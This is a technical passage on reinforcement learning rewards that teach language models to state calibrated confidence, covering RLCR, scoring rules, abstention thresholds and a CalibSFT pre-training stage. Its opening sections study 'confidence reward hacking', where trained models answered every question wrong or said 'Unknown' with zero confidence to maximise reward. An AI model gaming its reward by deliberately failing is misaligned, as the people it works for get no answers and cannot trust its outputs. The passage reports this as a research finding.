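The RLCR reward can favor deliberately wrong answers if the Brier term has too much weight relative to the correctness term. With the Brier term alone, an answer that is correct with probability $p$ gets an average reward of at most $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.21 at $p = 0.7$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, so the policy gets more reward by answering every question wrong. If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score from the correctness term, the best expected reward for trying to answer correctly is $p(2p-1)$. This is negative below $p = 0.5$, so a deliberately wrong answer still gets more reward on any question that the policy would probably get wrong.

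Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, they tested whether it happens in practice by training Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on several datasets. The table shows the percentage of questions the model then answered correctly on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the source texts.

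| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

On HotpotQA, the last two rewards hurt accuracy most on the hard questions, where the incentive to give up is strongest. In some cases the trained model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the theory only shows that the incentive exists, and a model doesn't always learn to act on it during training. Doubling the Brier term made accuracy collapse on DeepMath but hardly affected it on BigMath.

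Tan and colleagues connect these rewards to abstention through a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues. In a quiz with threshold $t$, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.8$, a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right answer gains. The company's decision has the same ratio, since a right answer saves \$2 compared with calling in staff and a wrong one loses \$8.

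A policy that states a confidence of $c$ is in effect agreeing to answer in every quiz with a threshold below $c$. If each threshold has a weight of $2(1-t)$, its total for a right and a wrong answer is

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

These are the RLCR rewards, so RLCR trains a policy for many abstention thresholds at once. A user can choose a threshold later, based on how serious an error would be.

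Other weights also make the expected reward highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability, but they penalise overstatement and understatement unequally. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, both lower it by 0.04. Models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident, as intended. But the theory doesn't guarantee that training will go well. With the reward above, accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness reward.

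### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

A reward can reinforce the right probability only if the policy sometimes states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three recent open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. When they trained one of these models, Qwen3 8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted its stated confidence between a few common values.

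The cause is the same gradient formula that makes low reward variance a problem. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the policy outputs 0.9 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in 1%. Outputting 0.3 gets 0.36 more reward on average, but because it is rare, the gradient on its logit is only 0.0036. If the policy output each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.09, or 25 times as large.

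Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program checks the answers.
2. Each answer's confidence target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result, coded 0 or 1. If 20 of 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2.
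3. The developer draws equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to state the target confidence on all these responses, but learns the reasoning and answer only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

In the example, the targets average 0.4, the true success rate, and also separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues compared these mixed targets with the success rate alone. After fine-tuning, AUROC on mathematics was 0.797 with the mixed targets and 0.735 with the success rate, which fits the earlier concern about question-level targets.

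They then tested the effect on five reinforcement learning methods. The table shows the results for RLCR, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight non-mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5 | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
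| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics but was worse than the untrained model at ranking answers on other subjects. Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best ECE and AUROC on both mathematics and the other subjects. The other four methods also improved on average with CalibSFT, although ECE got worse in 19 of the 80 pairs of method and benchmark.

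The whole procedure used more than twice as much computation as RLCR alone, although the paper describes the fine-tuning as needing little computation. Fine-tuning took 8.8 GPU-hours, compared with 127.3 for RLCR, but sampling 50 answers per question took another 147. Those samples can be reused for other methods. Sampling only 10 answers per question takes about 32 GPU-hours and gave nearly the same results after fine-tuning, with a total about 28% above RLCR alone. A comparison with RLCR trained for longer, on an equal computation budget, would show how much of the gain comes from the method.

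#### Abstention and routing in practice

Wang and colleagues also tested whether better confidence estimates let a model answer more questions safely. They set a limit on the error rate among the answers the model shows, then used half of the questions to find the lowest confidence threshold that kept within it. For each of 101 thresholds, they calculated an upper bound on the error rate that allows for chance, with a 95% probability that all the bounds hold at once. This procedure would work with any score that orders answers well across questions, because it doesn't treat confidence as a probability.

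On mathematics, with a 10% limit, the model could answer 31.4% of questions after RLCR alone and 62.6% with CalibSFT first. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have let it answer 82.0%. On the other benchmarks, with a 20% limit, no threshold was safe enough after RLCR alone, so the model had to abstain on every question. With CalibSFT first, it could answer 20.3%, compared with 54.5% under a perfect ranking. The thresholds for those benchmarks were chosen using labelled questions of the same kinds, so the test doesn't show that a threshold chosen on mathematics would be safe elsewhere.

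In a second test on mathematics, the model passed low-confidence questions to a stronger one, Qwen3.7-Flash. The threshold allowed accuracy to fall at most 2 percentage points below that of the stronger model alone. CalibSFT lowered the share of questions passed on from 45.9% to 39.2% and increased the reduction in the stronger model's token use from 23.3% to 36.1%. Accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 82.6% for the stronger model alone. The reduction in token use was smaller than the 61% share of questions kept, probably because those questions were easier and the stronger model would have needed fewer tokens to solve them.
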